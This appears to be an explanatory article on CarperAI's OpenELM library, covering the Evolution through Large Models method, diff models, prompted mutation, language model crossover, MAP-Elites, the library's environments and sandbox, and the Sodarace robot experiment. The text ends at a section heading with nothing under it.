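# OpenELM: CarperAI's open-source library for evolutionary search with language models

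## What OpenELM is, the idea behind it and who built it

OpenELM is an open-source Python library for evolutionary search with language models. A user defines a task and supplies a rough first attempt, such as a short program that draws a picture or builds a simulated robot. A language model produces altered versions of it, and the library scores each version, keeps the promising ones and repeats the process with those. The candidates can be code or ordinary text, such as poems or prompts. CarperAI, a research lab that worked on open language models, developed the library in 2022 and 2023. Apple's OpenELM, a family of language models from 2024, is unrelated.

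ELM stands for Evolution through Large Models, a method from OpenAI. In the 2022 paper of the same name, Lehman, Jain and colleagues took an older technique, genetic programming, and replaced its random changes with changes made by a language model.

### Genetic programming and its trouble with random edits

Genetic programming means evolving computer programs by changing them, testing them and keeping the better ones. The search starts with a population of programs, usually bad ones. A fitness function runs each program and scores it, for example by the number of test cases it passes or the distance a robot travels. The user therefore has to know how to recognise a good program, but doesn't have to know how to write one. Programs with higher scores are more likely to become parents, which a variation operator uses to make new programs. Mutation alters part of a single parent, such as by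 swapping a plus for a minus, while crossover combines pieces of two or more parents. The new programs are then scored, and the search continues until a program is good enough or the computing budget runs out.

The edits are the weak point. A small enough change to a weight in a neural network changes the network's behaviour only slightly, which lets a search improve it gradually. Code has no equivalent small change. Replacing one symbol may crash the program or make it compute something quite different. Useful changes also tend to require several edits together. Renaming a variable, for example, means changing it everywhere it occurs. A program with only half of those edits does not run, so it scores nothing and the search discards it before the rest can be made.

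Practitioners have often restricted the language by hand, choosing which functions, variables and control structures evolution may use, so that a random edit has a fair chance of producing something that works. This requires expertise in every new domain and limits what can evolve. In 2022, Lehman and colleagues judged that no method yet let genetic programming work at scale in the languages people actually program in without considerable tailoring of this kind.

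### What a language model changes

Programmers edit code with a purpose, and public repositories such as GitHub record their edits in millions of commits, which are saved changes to files, each with a short message describing the change. ELM's central claim is that a language model trained on human code and code changes can act as the mutation operator because it proposes sensible edits, which resemble those a programmer might make and can alter several connected places at once. The paper's main experiments used a diff model, a language model trained to output an edit when given a file and a message.

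To test the claim in isolation, Lehman and colleagues added bugs to a small function and gave each kind of mutation a single step to repair it. The function, 4-Parity, takes four bits and should return their sum modulo two. They misnamed the four variables in the sum, one after another, and for a fifth bug changed the modulus from two to three. With each added bug, the success rate of ordinary genetic programming mutation fell exponentially, and in 100,000 trials it never repaired all five. If a random edit has one chance in a hundred of repairing a given bug, two independent repairs in the same step have one chance in ten thousand, and five have one in ten billion. A diff model with 300 million parameters, very small even at the time, did repair all five. Its success rate dropped only when they added the fifth bug, which is a different kind of mistake from the misnamed variables.

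Evolution can normally make five repairs over several steps, but only if each partial repair improves the score. A program with one undefined variable crashes just like a program with four, so fixing only some of them does not help. A more serious limit of the test is that bug fixing suits a model trained on commits unusually well, because commit histories are full of bug fixes. The test is therefore good evidence that a language model can make several coordinated changes at once, but weaker evidence that its edits will be useful in a domain with no record of good changes.

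Lehman and colleagues are most interested in that second kind of domain. A model that edits code well can usually write it from scratch too, but they argue for adding an evolutionary algorithm because some kinds of program are rare in the model's training data or missing from it. The model has little to draw on when asked for one of these, and no reasonable amount of prompting will teach it a whole new domain. Genetic programming can in principle start from any program and reach any other, but in practice it often needs an impractically large number of mutations before the fitness score gives it any direction.

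The language model and the evolutionary search each make up for what the other lacks. The model only has to propose sensible edits to a Python program, without knowing what a good solution looks like, because the fitness score guides the search. Over many edits, the search can reach programs that the model could not have written in one attempt. The paper demonstrated this in Sodarace, a two-dimensional simulation of walking robots, where ELM turned mediocre hand-written starting designs into hundreds of thousands of working ones. Those designs could then be used to train a model that had seen none before. The argument for this approach depends on there being useful programs that a model cannot write on request. There are fewer of these as models improve, but there were very many for the model that Lehman and colleagues used.

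They also wanted a variety of good solutions. Quality-diversity search continually improves and diversifies a population to find many different solutions that are each good of their kind, whereas an ordinary evolutionary algorithm tends to converge on a single best solution and variations of it. In creative writing, for instance, a user may well prefer a range of good texts to choose from, as Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*. ELM used a quality-diversity algorithm called MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates into niches by their features and keeps the best one in each. Lehman and colleagues wanted this variety for training data, since a model learns more from varied examples than from thousands of near-copies. They also had a longer-term interest in open-endedness, the study of systems that would keep producing new and interesting things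 indefinitely, which they say no existing algorithm comes close to doing.

### CarperAI and the history of the library

CarperAI introduced itself as the newest lab within EleutherAI, a research collective known for training open language models. The lab worked mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model towards the outputs people prefer, and released a library for it called trlX. Its page on Hugging Face, where it shared its models, lists it as a non-profit and gives code generation as its other interest, which is the area OpenELM belongs to.

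Lehman and colleagues published the ELM paper through OpenAI on 17 June 2022. OpenAI did not release the diff model, a central part of the method, as CarperAI later noted in a blog post, *Diff Models* (2023), so anyone building on the method had to recreate that model. CarperAI created the OpenELM repository on 3 September 2022 under the MIT license, which lets anyone reuse the code.

At first the project was simply called ELM, and its purpose was replication. In the earliest README file, CarperAI planned to reproduce the paper in the original Sodarace environment and only then move on to harder code-generation problems. The plan had three stages, following the paper's own:

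1. build the diff models and MAP-Elites, and use them to generate robots;
2. train a language model on the robots;
3. use reinforcement learning to teach that model to design a robot on demand for a particular terrain.

Contributors met every Friday on EleutherAI's Discord server.

CarperAI (2022) released version 0.1 on 25 November. It included MAP-Elites, the Sodarace environment with hand-designed starting robots, an image-generation task, and a sandbox, which runs unchecked model-written code in isolation. Version 0.1.7 followed on 25 December. CarperAI listed it on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, under the paper's title, *Evolution Through Large Models*, and still described it as a replication. At that point the language model could mutate code only through prompting, and the reinforcement-learning stage was unfinished.

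On 27 January 2023, CarperAI released three diff models, trained on computers provided by Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. It added support for them in version 0.2.0 on 17 February, which also included a rewritten Sodarace simulator. Version 0.2.1 followed on 8 March with a set of programming puzzles. In the accompanying description, CarperAI still called the project a replication and reported that it had implemented everything except the reinforcement-learning part. Implementing the code does not mean that anyone had rerun the paper's experiments and obtained the same results.

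Then the ambition changed. For version 0.9.2, still the latest on PyPI, CarperAI dropped the word "replication" and presented OpenELM as a general library for evolutionary search in both code and natural language. The README of CarperAI's *OpenELM* sets out four goals:

- to release an open-source version of ELM together with its diff models;
- to work both with open models that users run themselves and with paid models such as OpenAI's, so that people with very different computing budgets can take part;
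- to provide a simple interface to a range of example environments that users can adapt to their own problems;
- to demonstrate the potential of evolution with language models.

Only the first of these concerns the paper directly, and the others are aims for a toolkit. None includes the reinforcement-learning stage. OpenELM's developers were no longer promising a finished reproduction of the OpenAI work.

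CarperAI's *Recent Releases of openelm* on GitHub lists six releases, the last of which is 0.2.1. Version 0.9.2 was released only on PyPI, and the jump in numbers can confuse anyone tracing the code. The last push of code to the repository was on 15 November 2023.

By about May 2025, ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, had counted 108 commits by nine people in CarperAI's *openelm* repository, none of them from the preceding year. Herbie Bradley had made 39 and Honglu Fan 28, together 62% of the total. Two contributors with the handles TheExGenesis and mathyouf had made 17 and 13, and the other five people had made 11 altogether. A somewhat larger group, 17 accounts, had proposed changes, and the project had accepted 99 of their 114 proposals. People have stayed interested in the project since the work stopped, and the repository had 715 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, on 1 April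 2025. The software dates from 2023 and reaches its language models through LangChain, a separate package that has changed a great deal since, so a new user will probably have to make some repairs before anything runs.

### Joel Lehman's part

Joel Lehman's name appears throughout OpenELM, but his day-to-day work on it is harder to determine. The idea behind the library is his. He was first author of the ELM paper while a research scientist at OpenAI, and had already worked on this kind of search for a long time. According to Stochastic Labs, where he became a resident after OpenAI, he had co-led OpenAI's Open-Endedness team and is known for co-inventing novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that rewards candidates only for differing from what the search has already found. He was affiliated with Stochastic Labs by the time he gave a conference talk on ELM.

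CarperAI's citation file for the library lists Lehman last among nine authors, and a 2024 book chapter describing the library lists him last among six. His link to the diff models is more direct, because CarperAI named him as one of the six members of its "diff models team". He is not among the nine committers or the fifteen most active accounts that proposed changes to the code.

There is no record of Joel Lehman holding a formal position at CarperAI. His Hugging Face profile lists CarperAI as his organisation, but that shows membership of a shared account, not a job title. His biographies for Stochastic Labs and for the conference mention OpenAI, Uber AI Labs and the IT University of Copenhagen, but not CarperAI. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* lists CarperAI as one of Bradley's affiliations and Stochastic Labs as Lehman's only one. Most likely, he worked with the group as an outside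 researcher, helping to shape the work and write it up, while Bradley, Fan and the others wrote the code.

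## How OpenELM uses language models to change code and text

OpenELM has three variation operators. A diff model writes an edit to an existing program. In prompted mutation, an instruction-following model rewrites a candidate according to a prompt. In language model crossover (LMX), a model continues a list of several candidates.

| Operator | What goes in | What comes out | Model needed |
|---|---|---|---|
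| Diff model | One file and a commit message | An edit to the file | One trained on commits |
| Prompted mutation | One candidate and an instruction | A complete new candidate | One trained to follow instructions |
| LMX | Several candidates, sometimes under a short heading | One or more complete new candidates | Any capable language model |

Diff models are for code, while the other two operators also handle ordinary text. With all three, the environment (the code that defines the task) gets new candidates from a class called MutationModel, which runs the language model. CarperAI built this class on LangChain, so users can replace a paid model with one that runs on their own machine.

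A made-up example shows how the operators differ. This Python function returns the heights of a row of blocks:

```python
def heights(n):
    return [i for i in range(n)]
```

For seven blocks, the function gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, which is a staircase. A search could start from this function and look for other shapes.

### Diff models

A diff is a compact record of a change to a file. It marks removed lines with a minus and added lines with a plus, under a header that gives the line numbers. If the commit message is "Made the heights rise and then fall", a diff model might write:

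```diff
@@ -1,2 +1,2 @@
 def heights(n):
-    return [i for i in range(n)]
+    return [min(i, n - 1 - i) for i in range(n)]
```

Applying this edit turns the staircase into a pyramid: 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0.

Lehman and colleagues took the idea of diff models from Alex Ray and Sam McCandlish, who had trained some in 2020. Each training example consists of the old file, the commit message and the diff, in that order. Ordinary language model training penalises a model for every token (a word or part of a word) that it predicts badly. Here the penalty, or loss, covers only the tokens of the diff:

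$$L = -\sum_{t \in \text{diff}} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

The model reads the file and the message, but it is trained only to predict the change.

At search time the commit message steers the mutation. In Sodarace, where a function called make_walker builds the robot, ELM picked one of three messages at random for each mutation:

- "Changed make_walker function." (40% of the time)
- "Changed parameters in make_walker function." (30%)
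- "Small change to make_walker function." (30%)

The commit messages suggest where to make a change and roughly how large it should be, but they don't describe a better robot. The search uses the fitness score to select better robots from the results. Because a user can write any message, commit messages give finer control than the mutation rate of ordinary genetic programming, at least if the model's changes match the message.

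The main evidence for diff models in the ELM paper is the 4-Parity test, where only the diff model could repair all five bugs in one mutation. For comparison with random mutation, Lehman and colleagues used Tiny GP, a small genetic programming tool. They made the comparison fairer by tuning its mutation rate by hand and restricting it to swapping single elements, since each bug was a single wrong element. Its operator was still very simple, and they acknowledge that more sophisticated ones exist. Unlike Tiny GP, the diff model could also use the commit message "Fixed bugs." and a comment explaining that the function should return 0 for even parity and 1 for odd.

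In a second test, which gave fewer clues to the correct code, Lehman and colleagues changed one or both plus signs to minus signs in a function that computes a quadratic. The function's comment does not make clear which signs are right. Adding the second bug left the diff model's success rate unchanged but sharply reduced that of random mutation.

### CarperAI's open diff models

CarperAI released diff models with 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters. It made them by further training CodeGen, Salesforce's family of code-writing models, on GitHub commits. It kept commits in 22 languages from repositories with at least 100 stars and a permissive licence, and dropped those with very short messages, which left 19 million. Each training example has four parts, each preceded by a tag: the file name (NME), the file before the change (BEF), the commit message (MSG) and the diff (DFF).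 To get an edit, a user supplies everything up to the DFF tag and the model writes the diff. The user can also add a diff header after the tag to specify which lines to change.

The models can process at most 2,048 tokens at once, and only about half of the examples fit within that limit. The 6B model was trained for one pass over the remaining 1.08 billion tokens, according to CarperAI's *Diff-Codegen-6B v2 Model Card*. CarperAI also tried cropping each file to the lines around the change. With cropping, 95% of the examples fit and the training data doubled, but the resulting model was significantly worse, probably because a sensible edit often depends on the rest of a function or class.

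The model card describes the 6B model as an experimental research artifact. CarperAI did not expect it to work on tasks other than code or to reason well about large pieces of code, and expected weaker results in rarer languages such as Lean and Coq. CarperAI advised against commercial use, although the licence permits it. It also recommended running the generated code in a sandbox because it might delete files or send requests over the internet.

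CarperAI tested the models on 1,000 Python bugs, some planted and some real. They had one attempt at each bug, and the table gives the share they repaired:

| Size | Diff model, loss on all tokens | Diff model, loss on the edit only | Original CodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 0.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 2B | 1.9% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| 6B | 2.3% | 4.8% | 4.5% |

Restricting the loss to the edit roughly doubled the success rate, so that part of ELM's method clearly matters. But at 6B parameters, the diff model fixed only three more bugs per thousand than plain CodeGen, which could easily be chance, and at 350M it did slightly worse. All the scores are low partly because a repaired function had to match the original exactly, so a correct repair written differently counted as a failure.

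On 4-Parity, with 3,200 attempts per model, the diff models did about as well as CodeGen, and the smallest diff model did better. CarperAI noticed that changing the prompt produced more varied code from the diff models than from CodeGen. Variety may matter more than bug fixing in an evolutionary search, but CarperAI reported no measurements of variety.

The 2B diff model did much worse in an outside test. In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) planted a bug in each of 164 short functions, in six programming languages, and asked models to repair them given a description of the correct behaviour. The diff model repaired 0.1% on average and none in Python, because its edits often had nothing to do with the bug. GPT-4 repaired 80.7%, and StarCoder, an open code model with 16 billion parameters, repaired 50.1%.

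StarCoder is eight times the size of the diff model, which must explain part of the gap. But StarCoder was also trained on commits, in a format where the model writes out the whole new file. Prompting it in that format gave the 50.1%, while an ordinary instruction gave only 26.5%. Commit histories therefore look like good training material, and the gap probably has more to do with the small size of CarperAI's models and their output format.

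Diffs can still work as an output format. Muennighoff and colleagues trained SantaCoder, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on shorter diffs that leave out unchanged lines. They also numbered the input lines so that the model could copy line numbers instead of counting. On a harder version of the test, without the descriptions, the model repaired 9.9% of the Python bugs, compared with 7.1% before this training and 3.8% after training to write whole files instead. Miscounting lines probably doesn't fully explain the trouble CarperAI's models had with diffs, since CarperAI had found its larger models good at counting lines.

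A near-zero score on bug fixing matters less for evolution, because an edit that misses the bug may still be a useful mutation if the program runs and some of the offspring improve. But much of the reason for using a diff model was to guide the search with commit messages, and that doesn't work if the edits have little to do with what the message requests.

### Prompted mutation

Prompted mutation needs no special training. The prompt contains a candidate and an instruction, and the model returns a complete new version. Given the staircase and the instruction "Make each step twice as wide", it might answer:

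```python
def heights(n):
    return [i // 2 for i in range(n)]
```

This gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3. The same method works on poems and prompts, which have no collection of commits to learn from.

Lehman and colleagues already had evidence for this approach in 2022. They repeated the 4-Parity test with models from OpenAI's API, some that edit text on instruction and others that write code from a prompt. Both kinds beat the diff model on this test and matched or beat it on the quadratic function. They concluded that other researchers could build on ELM without a diff model, which mattered because OpenAI had not released its own.

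That result weakens the case for training special diff models, but the API models were probably far larger than 300 million parameters, so their size may have mattered more than the way they worked. CarperAI's own comparison better isolates the effect of diff training, because each diff model has the same size and starting point as the CodeGen model it is compared with. In that comparison, diff training added almost nothing at 2B and 6B parameters.

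The remaining arguments for diff models are that an edit to a long file takes far fewer tokens than a rewritten file, and that a small open model can run on a laboratory's own hardware. A search can also train the model further on its own successful edits, as ELM did in Sodarace, although this is possible with a prompted model too if its owner allows it. Most users of a general library are probably better off prompting a good general model, and the operator then improves whenever they switch to a better model.

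### Language model crossover

LMX uses the habit of language models of continuing a pattern. Suppose that the prompt lists the three functions above: the staircase, the pyramid and the staircase with wide steps. The likeliest continuation is another function of the same sort, perhaps this one:

```python
def heights(n):
    return [min(i, n - 1 - i) // 2 for i in range(n)]
```

It gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, a low pyramid with wide steps that combines features of two parents, although the prompt contains no instruction to combine anything.

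Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Crossover*, write the operator as

$$\text{LMX}(x_1, \ldots, x_k) = \psi(\text{LLM}(\phi(x_1, \ldots, x_k)))$$

where φ joins the *k* parents into a prompt, typically with line breaks, and ψ extracts the usable candidates from the output. The algorithm picks parents at random, runs this step until it has enough children, adds them to the population and then cuts the population back to size by fitness. With one parent, LMX is a form of mutation.

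Prompting a language model with parents to produce children resembles an older family of methods, estimation of distribution algorithms, which fit a probability distribution to good candidates and draw new ones from it. Meyerson and colleagues checked the resemblance on strings of six binary digits. As they put more parents in the prompt, the model's probabilities for each digit came closer to the frequencies among the parents. Listing the parents from worst to best produced better children than the reverse, though the main experiments used a random order.

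They tried LMX in five domains:

- Binary strings, where the aim was to turn every digit into a 1. LMX reached the goal in 16 of 20 runs. One-point crossover, which joins the start of one string to the end of another, reached it in all 20 with the help of occasional random flips.
- Equations to fit a set of 5,300 data points. With Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, LMX found equations about as good as those of gplearn, a popular genetic programming tool. With Pythia, a general model of similar size, it did worse.
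- Gloomy quotations, which LMX had to make cheerful with as little change as possible. It beat a control that generated the same number of sentences from the original quotations alone, though some of its sentences were repetitive or incoherent.
- Prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion, scored by how red, green or blue the picture was. LMX clearly beat one-point crossover.
- Python programs that build Sodarace robots. Going from one parent to three generally filled more niches and raised the QD score. With the largest model, a 6B CodeGen, about 30% of the offspring were valid robots.

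The image result depended on a heading in the prompt that described the task in words. Without it, LMX did about as well as one-point crossover. In that domain, the advantage seems to have come from telling the model the goal, which a conventional operator cannot use. The equation result is respectable for such a simple method, but a run took roughly 100 hours on one graphics processor.

Meyerson and colleagues used OpenELM's version of Sodarace in their robot experiment but do not mention the library in the other four. The paper lists CarperAI as Lehman's affiliation, which links him to the lab more directly than his Hugging Face profile does.

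In LMX, all the parents and the child must fit into the model's context, the amount of text it can handle at once. If the model is unfamiliar with the kind of text being evolved, many of the children are unusable. The population can also converge too early on one kind of solution, as in any evolutionary search.

### Comparisons with hand-designed operators

According to the tutorial *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics* (2026), a fair comparison between language-model and hand-designed operators needs the same scoring, a strong conventional method where one exists, a version of the system without the language model, and equal budgets. The 4-Parity test falls well short of this, since it compares single mutations and uses a basic conventional operator, which is easier to beat than a good one.

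A language model can produce better candidates than a conventional operator but give worse results per dollar, because it costs far more to run. Conventional operators are essentially free, as *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) points out, so a search can go through millions of candidates. Searches with language models often keep only dozens or a few hundred. CarperAI's faster software cut the time for the 4-Parity test with the smallest CodeGen model from 5 minutes 44 seconds to 31 seconds, but random mutation still costs far less.

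Recent evidence favours language-model mutations over random ones, per candidate. In *EvoMO-SR* (2026), a system that evolves equations, replacing the model's mutations with random ones made the equations less accurate. That comparison covers only two datasets, with five runs each.

Siper, Khalifa and Togelius made a more demanding comparison in *ELMER* (August 2026), evolving trading strategies with Qwen3-8B, an open language model. Their system mutates an English description of a strategy and then translates it into a program. The conventional operator changes the program's syntax tree directly, using a hand-designed mix of edits such as altering a parameter or swapping an indicator. They ran 36 searches with each operator, and each search could evaluate 1,000 strategies. In the table, search efficiency is the area under the curve of the best validation score so far, so it is higher when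 a search finds good strategies early. The last column gives the average Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, on later market data not used in the search.

| Operator | Search efficiency | Sharpe ratio on later data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without further training | −109.0 | −0.22 |
| Trained on example mutations | 491.1 | 0.16 |
| Trained on examples labelled by size of change | 527.9 | 0.48 |
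| Hand-designed edits | 569.9 | 0.35 |
| Fully trained, mutating code | 693.0 | 0.30 |
| Fully trained, mutating English | 751.2 | 0.45 |

The untrained model performed far worse than the hand-designed operator. After two rounds of training on examples and preferences, it outperformed the operator, and its advantage in search efficiency is statistically significant. Siper and colleagues did not test the difference on later data for significance, so that difference is only suggestive.

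The hand-designed operator also contributed to the winner's success. Siper and colleagues used it to damage good strategies step by step, then reversed the steps to get examples of improvement for training. They matched the number of strategies that each search evaluated, not the amount of computation. *ELMER* is therefore good evidence that a trained model can make better use of a fixed number of evaluations, at least in this domain. It is also evidence that not every language model is suitable.

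Siper and colleagues asked for low, medium or high mutation strength and measured how often parent and child made different trading decisions. The correlation between the requested and actual change was 0.02 when they only added the words to the prompt, and 0.82 after they trained the model on measured changes. An ELM commit message such as "Small change to make_walker function" may likewise have little influence on how much the robot's movement changes, unless the model has learned what counts as small in that domain.

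In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky had language models mutate a program 300 times in a row, keeping every valid result regardless of fitness. They used 50 differently worded prompts and counted the distinct program structures in each chain of mutations, ignoring details such as whether a command turned left or right. A typical language-model chain produced about 10 structures, compared with about 143 for random replacement of parts of the program.

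One prompt that asked for "exploratory modifications" averaged 140 structures over 30 runs, almost as many as the random operator. Another asked for "a small mutation" and averaged 1.7, so most of its chains never left the structure they had settled on. Results also depended on the model. One version of GPT-5 Mini that reasons before answering reached 225 structures, while Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes produced only one. The comparison between models is less certain than the one between prompts, because Gurkan and colleagues ran each model only once with each prompt. All their experiments also used one small special-purpose language, and programs with the same structure can behave differently. Even so, the pattern is a problem for a method meant to find many different solutions. Gurkan and colleagues suggest testing prompts this way before a search and adding a mechanism that preserves diversity,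 as ELM did with MAP-Elites.

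## The search loop, the test environments and the Sodarace experiment

OpenELM's main way of preserving diversity is the same as ELM's: MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015.

### How MAP-Elites works

The user first chooses a few features that distinguish one candidate from another, such as a robot's height and width, and divides the range of each into intervals. Together the intervals form a grid, and each cell of the grid is a niche. The search then goes like this:

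1. Make some variations of one or more starting programs and place them in the grid.
2. Pick a filled niche at random and take its elite, the best candidate found there so far, as the parent.
3. Use a variation operator to make a child.
4. Run the child and measure its fitness and its features.
5. Find the niche that matches those features. If it is empty, or if the child scores higher than the elite there, put the child in it. Otherwise discard the child.
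6. Go back to step 2 until the computing budget runs out.

With LMX, which uses several parents, step 2 picks several niches.

Take an invented grid with only four niches, where fitness is the distance in metres that a robot travels. Two niches are already filled, and the search produces three more robots:

| Event | Short, narrow | Short, wide | Tall, narrow | Tall, wide | QD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
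| Start | 3 | empty | empty | 5 | 8 |
| A short, wide robot travels 2 m | 3 | 2 | empty | 5 | 10 |
| A tall, wide robot travels 7 m | 3 | 2 | empty | 7 | 12 |
| A tall, wide robot travels 6 m | 3 | 2 | empty | 7 | 12 |

The first new robot is the worst so far, but the algorithm keeps it because its niche is empty. The second replaces a weaker robot of the same build. The third travels further than two of the three robots in the grid, but the algorithm discards it because it is compared only with the robot in its own niche, which travels 7 metres. An ordinary search for the best score would have kept the third robot and dropped the first.

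Keeping weak but unusual candidates is useful because a child doesn't have to stay in its parent's niche. A small edit might make the 2-metre robot taller, producing the first tall, narrow robot or a tall, wide one that beats the 7-metre elite.

The last column is the QD score, the sum of the fitness of all the elites. In the notation of *GAE* (2026), where $A[c]$ is the elite in niche $c$ and $f$ is fitness, it is

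$$\mathrm{QD}(A) = \sum_{c \,:\, A[c] \neq \emptyset} f(A[c])$$

Only a better solution can replace an elite, so the QD score can't fall during a run as long as fitness is never negative. The score combines the number of filled niches with the fitness of their elites. A grid with a single robot that travels 12 metres scores the same as one with several robots whose distances add up to 12, so papers usually report the number of filled niches as well. QD scores are comparable only between runs that use the same grid and the same measure of fitness.

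The features can be semantic as well as physical. When Meyerson and colleagues used LMX to make gloomy quotations cheerful, their grid was a single row of 30 niches, which sorted sentences by how far their meaning had moved from the original. Fitness was a sentiment model's estimate of how positive the sentence was. Each finished grid therefore ranged from a barely altered quotation to a very cheerful sentence that had little to do with the original. They also tried picking parents from neighbouring niches instead of from anywhere in the grid. This gave a higher QD score for one of the three quotations and made no significant difference for the other two, so random choice seems a reasonable default.

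OpenELM includes two variants of MAP-Elites and a simpler alternative:

- CVT-MAP-Elites spreads a fixed number of points over the feature space and assigns each candidate to the nearest point, so the number of niches doesn't multiply with every added feature.
- Deep Grid MAP-Elites keeps several candidates in each niche, which helps when scores are noisy and a single lucky result could otherwise hold a niche for good.
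- The plain genetic algorithm has one population and no niches, and serves as a baseline.

Other software also uses MAP-Elites. *QDax* (2023) describes a library that runs it and many related algorithms on graphics processors, without a language model. According to *GAE*, OpenEvolve, a more recent system in which language models mutate programs, also keeps its programs in a MAP-Elites grid. Its prompts include the parent program and some of the best programs found so far.

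### How the library divides the work

OpenELM splits the loop among four classes. The ELM class starts the search and calls MAPElites, which holds the grid, picks the parents and selects which children to keep. MAPElites contains no code specific to robots or poems. It passes the parents to the Environment, which turns them into a prompt and gets a child from the language model through the MutationModel. The Environment then runs or reads the child, measures its fitness and features, and returns the results to MAPElites.

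The Environment, rather than the search algorithm, calls the language model because the right prompt depends on the task. A robot program, for example, needs different instructions from a poem. A user with a new problem therefore mainly has to write a new Environment, which defines how to create the first candidates, vary them and measure them. The search algorithm and the language model can stay the same.

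The settings for all four classes are in one file, and users can override them from the command line. For example, adding `env=image_evolution` to the command that starts a search switches the search to the image task.

### The five environments

CarperAI supplied five environments, partly as tests and partly as examples to adapt:

| Environment | What evolves | What the score can measure |
|---|---|---|
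| Sodarace | A Python program that builds a robot | How far the robot travels |
| Images | A Python program that returns a picture as an array of numbers | How closely the picture matches a target, for example |
| Programming puzzles | A solution, or a puzzle together with its solution | Whether the solution passes the puzzle's own check |
| Prompts | A prompt for a language model | How well a model does the user's task with that prompt |
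| Poetry | A poem | A language model's rating of the poem |

The image task is a simple test of code generation. It needs no physics simulator, and a person can see at a glance whether the search is working.

A programming puzzle is a short function that checks an answer. One puzzle might accept any number whose square is 144, and a program that returns 12 solves it. The check makes scoring easy, and many different programs can pass it. When the puzzles evolve too, the search can generate its own problems, but passing the check is then a poor score by itself, because a puzzle that accepts every answer is very easy to solve.

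The prompt environment is generic, and users fill in templates for their own task. In the poetry environment, a language model judges each poem's quality and the features that decide its niche.

### Running code that nobody has read

In the three code environments, a search runs thousands of programs that no person has checked. Most of the danger is accidental. A mutated program can loop endlessly, use up the computer's memory or delete files, as CarperAI warned in its model card *diff codegen 6b v2*. The search offers no protection, because a program that deletes the user's files still gets a high score if it builds a fast robot.

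OpenELM's sandbox therefore runs the programs in a container, which separates them from the rest of the machine. An ordinary container still shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and the network, so a program that exploits a flaw in the kernel can escape. OpenELM adds gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. The program's requests go to the substitute, so the program can reach far fewer flaws in the real kernel. The slowdown is small compared with that of a full virtual machine, and the documentation of Ray, a framework for running Python on many machines, puts the start-up time of a gVisor sandbox at tens of milliseconds. gVisor (2026) describes how the Chinese company Tencent uses gVisor to run very large numbers of coding agents.

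The sandbox also has a heuristic safety guard to stop code that looks dangerous. Its rules only catch what their author thought of, so the guard supplements gVisor rather than replacing it.

For quick tests, CarperAI also provided commands that start the sandbox server without the container, but the generated programs then run on the user's own machine with much less protection.

### ELM's Sodarace experiment

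A Sodarace robot consists of point masses joined by springs, some of which lengthen and shorten rhythmically like muscles. Lehman and colleagues represented each robot as a Python program that lists the masses and the springs between them. A simulator builds the robot from the list and measures how far it travels. The language model's training data contained no such programs, so any skill at designing robots would have to come from the search.

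**Generating robots.** The MAP-Elites grid divided height, width and mass into 12 intervals each, which makes 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 niches. Lehman and colleagues wrote four starting programs, or seeds, by hand:

- Square, which joins a few masses into a square;
- Radial, which arranges the masses in a circle;
- CPPN-Fixed and CPPN-Mutable, which place masses and springs with a compositional pattern-producing network, a set of mathematical functions that generates regular patterns. Evolution could rewrite the core of this network only in CPPN-Mutable.

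The Sodarace experiment included three runs from each seed, with 1,024,000 evaluations per run. Each run averaged nearly 600 evaluations per niche, and the runs together evaluated over 12 million robots. A diff model with 300 million parameters generated the mutations.

After a first series of runs, Lehman and colleagues collected the edits that MAP-Elites had accepted and trained the diff model further on them. Nobody had to label these edits, because MAP-Elites accepted an edit only if the child filled an empty niche or beat the elite there. With the retrained model, the search filled more niches and reached a higher QD score, and more of the edits produced programs that ran. The paper shows these gains in charts but doesn't give the numbers in the text.

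The Sodarace experiment is good evidence that a model can learn from its own successful mutations in an unfamiliar domain. However, Lehman and colleagues compared the model with conventional mutation only on small bug-fixing tests, so the experiment does not show that the model beats conventional mutation in Sodarace. A well-designed random mutation operator, with far more evaluations for the same money, might also have done well there.

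Evolution has to start again for each new problem, whereas a trained model can produce a solution immediately. Lehman and colleagues wanted a model that could write a robot suited to a given terrain. Reinforcement learning could in principle teach this by rewarding robots that travel far, but a model that never writes a working robot gets no reward to learn from. They solved this by first training the model to imitate the evolved programs.

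The researchers left out the robots descended from the Radial seed because they moved chaotically. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference at the start can completely change the result, so a high score for such a robot may reflect luck more than design. Excluding them was sensible, but it shows that the search can fill its grid with high-scoring robots that aren't worth learning from, and that a person had to notice the problem.

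Lehman and colleagues assembled datasets of 280,000 and 95,000 programs from the other runs. They trained language models on this data to write Sodarace robots without regard to terrain. Most of the data consists of programs that were not in any final grid, because the final grids could hold at most 15,552 programs in total (nine runs of 1,728 niches each).

The last stage added a network that converts a terrain into input for the language model. The model wrote a program for a robot, the simulator tested the robot on that terrain, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model according to how far the robot travelled. The terrains included walls, bumps and a tunnel. The resulting model could design robots suited to particular terrains, although the only training data at the start had been a few hand-written programs.

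The reinforcement learning stage was also the least reliable, and Lehman and colleagues describe it as brittle. In a further test, they varied the height of the tunnel, which should require robots of different heights, but the model failed to adapt its designs. Distinguishing a few very different terrains is easier, since the model only needs to learn one good robot for each. The tunnel test was closer to their ultimate goal of a model that designs robots for conditions it was not trained on. The experiment shows that all three stages can be connected and made to work, but its best evidence is for the evolutionary search.

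### How much of it OpenELM reproduced

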